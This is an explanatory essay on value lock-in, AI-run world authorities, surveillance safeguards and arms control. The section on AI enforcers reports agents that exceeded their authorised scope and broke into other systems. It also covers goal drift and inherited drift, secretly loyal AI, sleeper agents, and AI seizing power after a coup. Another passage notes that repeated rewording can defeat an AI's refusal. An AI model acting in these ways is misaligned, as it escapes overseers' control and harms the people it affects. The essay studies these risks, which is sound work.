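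They also suggest majority votes, which would remove drift that affects individual systems at random. Suppose that five AI judges each err one time in ten, independently of one another. The majority errs only when at least three of them are wrong about the same case, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent. With eleven judges it would be about 0.03 per cent.

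If all five judges make the same mistakes, though, the majority errs 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single judge. If all five share half of their mistakes, the majority errs about 5 per cent of the time, and adding more judges of the same kind would barely help.

Today's AI systems share many of their mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

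These studies tested knowledge and judgment, not loyalty, so they are only indirect evidence about value drift. But a world authority's judges would probably be copies of a single system, which makes shared errors more likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or underlying design, and when they are more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), majority votes were most accurate when they combined leading commercial models with models that anyone can download. A ruler who wants all his judges to have identical values has a reason to avoid such a mixture.

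### Watching everyone else

The institution would also have to deal with people who had never been loyal to it. Finnveden and colleagues think it would mainly have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It could probably let them say what they liked, because speeches would not win over its machines. But if certain arguments could change the machines' values, it might suppress those arguments.

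The most intensive option would have one human-level AI watch each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably matched the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost about $88,000, and watching everyone about $720 trillion, more than five times what the world produces. The price of computation has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. A decade of such falls would bring the cost of watching everyone down to somewhere between 2 per cent and nearly all of today's world output. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make computing cheaper and the world far richer, and constant surveillance would be affordable only if at least one of these happened on a large scale.

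Surveillance would probably protect a regime better than it would protect the world from a single engineered disease. Overthrowing a dominant institution would likely take many suspicious steps, so the watchers could miss several and still stop the plot.

### How low the risk of failure must be

If an institution has the same chance p of failing every year, it has an even chance of lasting a thousand years when

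(1 − p)^1000 = 0.5

The yearly risk must therefore be below about 0.07 per cent. Soviet rule lasted 74 years, which suggests a yearly risk of 1.35 per cent, about twenty times as high. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk could be no more than about one in 1.4 million.

Natural disasters alone might exceed that limit for a human society. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance of permanently destroying civilization this century. If that risk stayed constant, civilization would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. AI would be less vulnerable, since it cannot catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if an asteroid or a volcano darkened the sky.

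Rulers would not need such a low risk at the start. MacAskill describes a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. If they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves in each later one, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. To rule for ever, they would have to keep getting better at holding on to power. If the chance of losing it stayed at 10 per cent per period, they would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting 1,270 years, and they would eventually fall.

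Even a perfectly loyal institution could meet a more powerful alien civilization, run out of usable energy or be destroyed by a universe-wide physical event. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve it by allowing nothing to change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, but the only estimate they consider fairly robust is that the probability is at least 20 per cent. They are more confident about storing values and suppressing rivals than about alignment and drift, because they cannot show that they have thought of every way values might change.

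Somebody would also have to want such an institution. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AGI might cause so much upheaval in a single year that leaders would seek much greater stability just to survive, and that extending this stability might then take little more effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time because the government would face no competition from other states, which would make the constitution's design enormously important. MacAskill's personal judgment is that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future is, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover, though he is not confident that the events he describes will occur.

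### Rivals, rot, surprises and quarrels

Holden Karnofsky argues in a series of essays that this may be the most important century in human history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he says that lock-in is one of the least developed parts of his case. He thinks technology could remove several causes of change, including ageing, natural disasters and the difficulty of controlling a large country, but he sees no particular reason why it would stop governments from attacking one another. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a dominant institution, so their argument does not apply to a world of several armed powers.

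Karnofsky suggests that competition might also end if the major powers divided up space, or if settlements there were too hard to attack. If competition continued, the outcome might still be predictable, because the hardest-working and most aggressive beings might fill the galaxy, much as Bostrom fears. Karnofsky also notes that an open society has repeated opportunities to lock itself in, and once it does, it may never reopen. Over a long enough time, this makes lock-in more likely even if most governments do not want it.

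Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that immortality does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal too, but it also changes and "rots" over time. Hanson also doubts that an AI's values could be kept separate from everything else it knows. Finnveden and colleagues accept that they may not be separable, so they rely on resetting and supervising the AI. This answers part of the objection, because an AI, unlike a nation, can be restored to its original state. But resetting an AI enforcer also erases what it has learned, which could put it at a disadvantage against opponents who remember.

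A restored judge would also know nothing about the world since the founding. Suppose the founders banned weapons that can kill millions, and centuries later somebody invents a machine that cures most diseases but can also make such a weapon. The judge would have to learn a lot of new science before deciding, and its verdict might depend on who taught it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest some signs that a judge has drifted rather than learned: its verdict plainly contradicts the original values, a less-informed copy rejects its reasoning after reading an accurate summary, or the verdict changes with the order in which the judge heard the arguments.

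If the copies could not agree, the institution could choose a safe but inferior option and avoid the subject in future. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or stop all technological progress. A society that stopped progress too early could not leave the Earth before the sun makes it uninhabitable, in one or two billion years. It might also fail to recognise a new kind of threat. Finnveden and colleagues also allow that all minds that reflect deeply enough may reach similar moral conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different values.

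The founders might also disagree about what to lock in, which Finnveden and colleagues consider a much larger obstacle than cost. They speculate that AI could help, because rival powers could design a system to pursue a compromise between their goals and then arm it to enforce the compromise. The powers could begin with a few rules and add others over centuries. MacAskill describes a treaty between two countries in which each would verify that all of the other's military and police AI was built to obey the treaty.

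Such a system might have helped in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should give up what first. A machine that both sides trusted could have taken control of their weapons at the same moment. But each side would have needed proof that the other had not tampered with it. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could order his AI staff to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors until military systems had it too. Inspectors might find such loyalties very difficult to detect. Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them.

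### AI enforcers in 2026

AI in 2026 is much less reliable than the enforcers the argument requires. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that year that their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond their authorised scope during security tests and broken into other organisations' systems.

Experiments on goal drift show some improvement. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals during long tasks, some longer than 100,000 tokens. All of the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and were under pressure to abandon the goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents told to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits kept to this goal well under similar pressure. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift.

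This is a problem for an institution in which AI systems read one another's work. Resetting an enforcer would not help much if it then read the records of another system that had drifted, and a supervisor could drift in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that testers might pick up drift from the systems they test. They reply that a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm and have all the others reset, but this works only if some testers remain unaffected.

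Unreliable AI enforcers could make a world order less stable than one run by people. Human soldiers differ from one another, so a mutiny in one regiment may not spread to the next, but copies of one AI system have the same flaws. If a hidden fault had a 1 per cent chance each year of disabling all the enforcers at once, the order would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. Finnveden and colleagues are especially unsure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised world.

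The enforcers could also take power themselves. Forethought considers a group that stages a coup with AI that only appears to share its goals. The coup might succeed at first, but the AI could later seize power from the group. By then, the leaders might have replaced the soldiers and officials who could have resisted the AI. An AI that took over a dominant institution could use the same stored copies, surveillance and obedient machines to keep its own goals in place.

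## Can surveillance be built so that its operators cannot abuse it?

Anyone who captures a surveillance system, whether a general, a president or a disloyal AI, gets one that already works. Julian Sanchez made this point in a 2013 post for the Cato Institute about the National Security Agency's telephone records. He imagined a government that puts compulsory cameras in people's homes but switches them on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years. But the cameras would be hard to remove, and later officials might use them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment.

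Bostrom quotes this passage and writes of "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a would-be tyrant would only need to switch on. The danger matters to him because he considers building the means of total surveillance in advance and leaving them mostly unused, since the warning before a new weapon spread might be only hours or days. He argues that a careful project begun in calm times could make tyranny less likely if it replaced a hasty one begun in a crisis. But he concedes that even a well-guarded system might have flaws that appear only after a period of normal use, or might inspire imitations that lack its safeguards.

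### Why good rules are not enough

In a 2014 debate with Sanchez, the legal scholar Benjamin Wittes argued that people should discuss the rules for surveillance rather than fear the capabilities. He thought the Constitution had restrained ordinary police and could restrain the NSA too. Sanchez replied in Cato Unbound's *Rules and Architectures* (2014) that rules can change much faster than equipment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress loosened the rules on surveillance, and President Bush then secretly ordered a programme that went beyond even the loosened rules.

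Sanchez thinks the design of a system matters as much as its rules. In many countries, officials who want to tap a telephone take a court order to the telephone company, whose lawyers check it and whose technicians connect the tap. In 2014 Vodafone revealed that six countries demanded direct access to its network. Officials there could tap as many lines as they liked without involving the company, and only the government had records of the taps. Even if these countries had the same laws as the others, nobody outside the government would notice a violation. Companies are sometimes a weak check. American companies at first obeyed Bush's directives, but eventually insisted on court orders.

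Carrie Cordero, who also took part in the debate, thought that evading the NSA's safeguards would take a large conspiracy or massive incompetence. She pointed to the agency's very low rate of violations, but the agency had reported that rate itself. The Justice Department's Inspector General found "widespread and serious" misuse of the FBI's powers to obtain call records. Sanchez's post for the Cato Institute lists false statements to a court, improper access to journalists' records and a pattern of not reporting possible violations to the oversight board.

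### Letting a system see without letting its operators look

Bostrom suggests structured transparency as a safeguard. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) defines this as enforcing standards, agreed in advance, for who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

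"Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" divides the aim of allowing only the intended uses of data into five parts. Input privacy hides data from the people who process it. Output privacy prevents people who receive a result from inferring the data behind it. Input verification shows that the data come from a trusted source, and output verification shows that the processing was correct. Flow governance determines who can change the rules for using the data.

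Human inspectors are an imperfect safeguard against abuse, because an auditor who examines police footage could also misuse it. Hobbes described a similar regress in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, where he wrote that anyone who sets a judge over the sovereign makes a new sovereign, who needs a third to punish him, and so on without end. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem and think cryptography can largely solve it.

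One of the main tools is secure computation, in which several computers process data that none of them can read. Suppose two police districts want to know their combined number of alerts without revealing their own figures. They agree to ignore the hundreds in any total, so 107 counts as 7. The first district has 7 alerts and splits this into 52, 31 and 24, which add up to 107. The second has 5 and splits it into 60, 80 and 65, which add up to 205. Each of three computers gets one number from each district and adds the two, giving 112, 111 and 89. These add up to 312, so the answer is 12, and each computer has received only random-looking numbers. Similar methods can in theory run any program, including one that classifies video. The secrecy fails if the owners of all three computers pool their data.

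A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could show that somebody is old enough to enter a bar without revealing their name or address, or that an officer had a warrant for every search without naming the suspects. One proposal applies the idea to nuclear disarmament. Inspectors would send neutrons through a warhead into detectors that the owner has partly filled beforehand. A genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total, which reveals nothing about its design, while a fake would produce uneven totals.

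Threshold keys divide the power to decrypt data so that, for example, any four of five keyholders can decrypt it together but three cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979, based on the fact that four points determine a cubic curve. The key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder has one other point on the curve. Any four keyholders can reconstruct the curve and find the key, while three points leave every possible key equally likely.

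A tamper-evident log is a record in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, all the later fingerprints stop matching, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change.

### One alert, from sensor to arrest

Suppose a camera films a woman assembling something in a rented garage. A system that used all these tools might work as follows.

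1. The camera signs the footage, which later proves where and when it came from. It splits the footage into parts and sends one to each of five organisations, none of which can view it alone.
2. The organisations' computers jointly run the detection program. Nearly all footage produces no match, and the organisations delete it unseen.
3. This footage produces a match. The computers also produce a proof that they ran the approved program.
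4. Four of the five keyholders release two minutes of video to an officer, with the woman's face blurred.
5. The officer thinks she may be building a bomb and asks for her name and address, which requires a second vote and a judge's approval.
6. The police go to the garage. If she is repairing a radio, they leave, and she learns who watched the video and why. If they arrest her, her lawyer can check the signature, the proof and the approvals.
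7. Every step adds an entry to a log, and newspapers and opposition parties keep copies of its latest fingerprint.

This would protect people better than the blurring and redaction in the High-tech Panopticon, where the authorities hold the original footage, but it would be expensive. If encryption multiplied the cost of classifying everybody's video and sound by a hundred, to take an illustrative figure, the cost would rise from about 6 per cent of world output to six times world output. Trask and colleagues noted in 2020 that computing directly on encrypted data is slow even for simple tasks, and that splitting the data among several computers takes less computation but many more messages. The camera could instead run the program itself and send data only if it found a match. This would be much cheaper, but a plotter could tamper with a camera in his own home or around his own neck.

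Encryption does not reduce false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people a day, the keyholders would get about 93 requests a second. At that rate, they would have to let software approve routine requests under a standing policy and vote only on changes to it. Anyone who wanted to abuse the system would then try to change the policy.

An officer could also photograph the screen. Trask and colleagues accept that no technology can fully stop people from copying what they have seen, though the log would show who had seen it. The log records only what passes through the system. If a government secretly ran a second cable from the cameras, its use would leave no entries, so somebody independent would also have to inspect the hardware.

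### Five keyholders

Suppose that four of five keyholders must agree, and that each has a 0.1 probability of going along with an abuse, independently of the others. The chance that at least four do so is

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

or about 0.05 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that one faction captures all five, by appointing them, bribing them or threatening their families. The chance of abuse becomes

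0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00046 = 0.0504

or about 5 per cent, more than a hundred times as high. The table shows what happens if the system requires fewer or more votes. The last column assumes that the keyholders are honest but that each is out of reach 10 per cent of the time.

| Votes needed | Abuse, independent corruption only | Abuse, with a 5% chance of capture | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|---|
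| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

Requiring a fifth vote barely reduces the risk once capture is possible, but it makes the system fail much more often when someone really is building a bomb. Even with four votes, the keyholders would miss more plots than a detector that finds 99 per cent of them.

If these were yearly figures, the system would have an even chance of going 1,500 years without abuse if independent corruption were the only risk. Including capture reduces that to about 13 years. The best protection is therefore to choose keyholders whom no single faction can control together, such as courts, opposition parties and rival states. Rival states would be especially hard to capture together, though they might refuse proper requests out of spite. A singleton has no rival states, and although it could still have independent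 courts and parties, they would all be subject to the same police.

### Citizens who watch the watchers

The science fiction writer David Brin proposed a different remedy in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin expects cameras to spread whatever people do, and he thinks the second city would be freer because citizens could catch officials who abused their power.

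The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal access to information does not give people equal power. A citizen who can see everything about a police officer still cannot arrest him. Brin's remedy depends on courts, newspapers and voters who can punish the abuses that cameras reveal, and a tyranny would have weakened all of these. Brin's proposal also works better for streets than for homes. If everybody could look through the Panopticon's cameras, stalkers could follow their victims and plotters could see the police coming.

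A more limited version would expose only the operators. The authorities could publish the log with private details removed, and randomly chosen citizens could check whether officers had good reasons for looking at people's footage. If they checked one search in twenty, an officer who made fifty improper searches would have a 92 per cent chance of having at least one checked. That would probably deter an officer from spying on his former wife. It would do less to stop a government that ordered the spying, because citizens would have reason to fear reporting it, especially if they wore cameras themselves.

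### A short list with an expiry date

Another safeguard is to give the system very little to enforce. Bostrom says his argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly opposes and to settle interstate disputes that could devastate civilization. A singleton limited to these functions might ban a few weapons and leave taxes, religion and family life to local governments.

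Popular disapproval is a poor test on its own, since very large majorities have also disapproved of heresy and homosexuality. The list would need a second condition, that the act could kill large numbers of people. Even then, the public might be unable to check the list, because the detection program would contain descriptions of the banned weapons and the authorities would want to keep it secret. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the police were running the program the keyholders had approved, but everyone else would have to take the keyholders' word that it did not also look for banned books.

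Sunset clauses make a power expire unless legislators renew it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to justify the NSA's collection of telephone records, was originally due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing it by large majorities, though Sanchez doubts that the legislators who voted for it knew they were approving bulk collection. It lapsed on 1 June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended bulk collection. The expiry date gave opponents some leverage, but only after they had found out about the programme.

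A sunset clause ends the legal permission for surveillance but leaves the cameras in place. Designers could build cameras that shut down unless the keyholders sign a new permit every year. A future tyrant would then have to replace or modify the cameras, which is slower and more visible than changing a law.

### Machines that refuse

Human officers can refuse to take part in abuse, but AI systems that replaced them would have to be designed to refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar propose that developers and governments agree on rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. Independent teams would test whether the systems obey these rules, and auditors would look for secret loyalties in the models, the training data and the code. Security measures would have to stop even a company's senior executives from using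 a version of its AI without safeguards.

They also want to divide control of the machines. No single person would direct enough military systems to stage a coup. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers so that the systems would be less likely to all fail together, much as a varied group of keyholders is harder to capture.

An AI meant to refuse unlawful orders has to withstand repeated attempts. If it recognises an unlawful order 99 per cent of the time, an operator who rewords the order 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting it through at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. A human officer would remember the earlier attempts and might report them, whereas a fresh copy of an AI would have no record of them unless it could read the log. Even an AI that never made a mistake would carry out an abusive order that was lawful.

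### A dispute over who sets the limits

In 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department, now also called the Department of War, disagreed over limits on the department's use of Claude. The department used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

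Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported lawful foreign intelligence work but argued that the law on domestic surveillance had not caught up with AI. He wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

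The department denied that it wanted to do this. Zeale reports that Emil Michael, one of its undersecretaries, said mass domestic surveillance was already unlawful and the department would never engage in it. If so, Anthropic's exception would not have blocked anything the department intended to do. But a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out the use that worried Amodei if he was right that it was legal. The two men may also have meant different things by "mass surveillance", since officials might not apply the term to the use of records that anyone can buy.

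President Trump then ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic and, according to Fortune (2026), accused the company of endangering troops. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, as far as it knew, its exceptions had not affected a single government mission, and that it would go to court.

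The courts disagreed, partly because they were applying different laws. In August a federal court in California set aside one designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in that case covered sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company enforcing its contract in good faith. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court found unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

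On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. It held that Anthropic had "manipulated" its product, in the legal sense, by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government might now use this law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

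If the ruling stands, a supplier that builds refusals into its AI, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, could lose government business for doing so. The ruling does not make mass surveillance lawful. The worry behind it is reasonable, because an army cannot easily rely on a tool whose supplier decides what it will do. A company also answers mainly to its owners, rather than to voters as an elected government does. But Sanchez's telephone companies show why it can help to have someone outside the government who can refuse. A supplier is a weak check, because the government can buy from another one.

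### Who writes the list, and who can change it

A dictatorship could run the system in the garage example without changing the cryptography. It would only have to add criticism of the government to the list of prohibited acts. The camera's signature would still be valid, the proof would be correct, the keyholders would follow the rules, and the log would be complete. Trask and colleagues recognise this when they ask for whom an "ideal" flow of information is ideal. Their tools can enforce a decision about who may know what, but people have to make that decision.

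The list also has to change when somebody invents a new weapon, and Bostrom thinks there may be only hours to act. The system would therefore need a fast way to add items, which a faction would also try to use. One compromise is to let four keyholders add an item immediately but have it expire after thirty days unless a large majority of an elected assembly confirms it. A faction could add the item again on the thirty-first day, so the rules would have to forbid repeats, and someone would have to judge whether a reworded item counted as a repeat.

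Somebody must also appoint the keyholders. A president who could replace one of them each year would control four of the five within four years without breaking any rule.

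## Can dangerous technology be contained without a single world authority?

A president who appoints all the keyholders controls the surveillance system, and under a singleton no foreign government could object. Some writers have therefore looked for ways to control dangerous technology while leaving several independent powers in place.

Assadi's three-stage model begins with a world government, which could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that almost nobody wants. Without one, states might still coordinate closely enough to impose the same bans on one another. If they can't, a society might still be able to ignore its competitors and live as it liked, provided defence became much easier than attack. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers almost everywhere else, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach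 the islands.

Assadi finds it hard to see how anything could restrain competition if all three conditions were missing. The chance that all three are missing is then a lower bound on the chance that competition decides humanity's future:

P(competition decides) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

It is only a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition, or might collapse. Assadi doesn't put numbers on the three chances. If they were 60, 60 and 70 per cent, the result would be about 25 per cent. He adds that the figure should be lower if humanity might die out or lose control to AI first. With a 10 per cent chance of that, it would be about 23 per cent.

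The three chances are probably linked, since the mistrust that prevents a world government could also prevent coordination. Changing the second number from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the result to 38 per cent. The result would fall below 1 per cent if each number were about 0.21, meaning that each remedy had almost a four-in-five chance of appearing even after the earlier ones had failed.

Assadi's model is about competition, so it doesn't cover a lone attacker with a home-made virus. But coordination and defence could also protect against some of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes.

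### Cooperation without a sovereign

The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that people often solve collective action problems without a ruler. Assadi cites her example of Alanya, a town on the Turkish coast where too many boats were competing for fish. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots, far enough apart that the boats did not interfere with one another. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along by one every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers monitored the system themselves, which was easy because each would notice at once if another boat was in his spot.

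The fishers did live under a state, though, and it would have punished anyone who settled a dispute with a gun. States have no authority above them, but they have sometimes cooperated. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out CFCs, the industrial gases that were destroying the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

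CFCs are a mild case of what Bostrom calls a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many small harms add up. They were easy to restrict because few companies made them and affordable substitutes soon appeared. Almost every economy still depends on fossil fuels, and states have made much less progress in restricting those.

Weapons are harder still, because a concession can change the balance of power. Assadi, following the political scientist James Fearon, imagines two countries that agree on the likely outcome of a war between them. The stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so the weaker could avoid war by giving it 60 per cent of what they dispute. But this would make the stronger country even stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding the rest later. The weaker country may therefore prefer to fight now.

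### What inspections add

Inspections can make a treaty self-enforcing, which means that each party keeps it out of self-interest even though nobody stands above them. Suppose that two countries get 3 points a year each while both keep a disarmament treaty. A country that arms in secret gets 5 points a year until the other finds out. After that both arm, and each gets 1 point a year for ever. Let k be the number of years before discovery, and let δ be the value that a country places on a point next year compared with a point now. Keeping the treaty is at least as good as cheating when

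δ^k ≥ 1/2

A country that values next year's points at 90 per cent of this year's will keep the treaty if it expects the other side to discover any cheating within about six and a half years. At 80 per cent, it has to expect discovery within about three years. The only punishment for cheating is that the other side also starts to arm. That threat doesn't deter a country that could win outright before anyone notices, so inspectors must be able to find a weapons programme before the weapon is finished.

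The International Atomic Energy Agency sets itself deadlines of this kind. It assumes a state could make a bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. Its inspectors weigh material, seal containers and install cameras. In 1992 they analysed samples from North Korea and found evidence that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Despite this evidence, other governments did not stop North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. In Iraq, inspectors missed a secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. The agency later gained wider powers.

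Inspections also helped the United States and the Soviet Union disarm. Under a 1987 treaty, they destroyed 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors watched the other. But a self-enforcing treaty lasts only as long as both sides want it. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

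The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. In the formula's terms, k was about twenty years. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that Soviet officials had assumed the Americans were cheating too, which is the kind of distrust that Hobbes describes.

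Inspections might not have caught the programme, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Plutonium, by contrast, is rare and has few peaceful uses, so a missing quantity is grounds for suspicion. Treaties therefore work much better against black balls that depend on a large plant or an unusual material.

### Deudney's mutual restraint

Daniel Deudney, from whom Torres took the word "omniviolence", argues that there is a third arrangement besides independent states and a world ruler. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he says that people need protection from anarchy, where nobody restrains anyone, and equally from hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. He uses "negarchy" for an order in which the members bind one another so that none can attack or rule the rest.

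Deudney's main historical example is the United States between its founding and the Civil War. The states gave up the right to make war on one another, but they kept their own militias and the federal army stayed small. In *Federalist No. 46* (1788), James Madison calculated that the federal government could support an army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, while the states could call on nearly half a million. Such a union is not a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because its members could defeat it. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made anarchy too dangerous for the world as a whole, but he wants states to bind one another through deep arms control instead of handing the weapons to a world state.

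In the American example, the restraints that kept the federal government from oppressing the states also kept it from ending slavery within them, and the arrangement broke down in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. A world order of this kind might have to tolerate tyranny in some of its members. It would also do little about a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a few individuals can cause devastation, unless every member policed its own people. It is best suited to a Type-2a vulnerability, in which the danger comes from powerful states that have reason to strike first or to race.

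### Getting the defence ready first

Bostrom proposes differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. He would also avoid developing any method of altering the climate that a single person could use. He would speed up technologies such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to detect secret weapons programmes.

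The principle makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order of invention still matters. Suppose a new weapon carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year until a defence exists. The total risk is 40 per cent if the defence comes ten years after the weapon, but 14 per cent if it comes three years after.

Researchers would need some idea of which technologies are dangerous before anyone invents them. Bostrom accepts that the principle makes no sense if the colour of every ball in the urn comes as a surprise, so he supposes that the balls also have textures that hint at their colour. Ćirković is more hopeful. He compares technology to a car, which its owner may not understand but a good mechanic does, knowing how the parts fit together and which ones tend to fail. He thinks researchers could draw a similar map of possible technologies,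 using patent analysis, expert surveys and computer models, and that anyone who calls this impossible should have to prove it. The comparison is too optimistic, because mechanics learn from thousands of broken cars and researchers have no black balls to study. But a rough map could still help, since biologists already know that some experiments are riskier than others.

Specific defences are furthest along against engineered disease. An attacker who wants to build a virus may need to order DNA from a company, and many companies check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. Bostrom suggests limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, so that people could not simply buy their own synthesis machines. The current checks are weak. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered fragments of the 1918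 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them.

Screening can also fail if just one company does not do it properly, because an attacker needs only one supplier. If each of 40 companies had a 95 per cent chance of screening properly, the chance that at least one did not would be 87 per cent. Screening is therefore only a partial remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities. It depends on agreement between countries, but they would need to regulate only a small industry.

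Cleaner indoor air needs no agreement at all. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or kill germs that people breathe out. Engineers often estimate the chance of catching an airborne disease in a shared room as

1 − e^(−D)

where D is the dose, which falls in proportion as the supply of clean air rises. If the chance of infection is 50 per cent, six times as much clean air would reduce it to about 11 per cent.

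People also infect one another at home and outdoors. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and that half of these infections happen in buildings where cleaner air prevents five-sixths of them. Each person then infects 1.75 others on average. The epidemic still grows, but one case leads to about 270 new cases in the tenth round of infection instead of 59,000, which gives doctors much more time to develop a vaccine.

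This is a small version of Assadi's defensive advantage. A country with clean air is safer even if its neighbours do nothing, and the filters would be of little use to a dictator trying to control people. They would help against Type-1 attacks with an airborne disease and Type-0 accidents such as a laboratory leak, but not against bombs or diseases that spread in other ways.

Governments can also restrict a few essential inputs. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons more than eighty years after Hiroshima. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines needed to make the most advanced AI chips. Such limits can help with Type-1 and Type-2a vulnerabilities as long as the input stays scarce.

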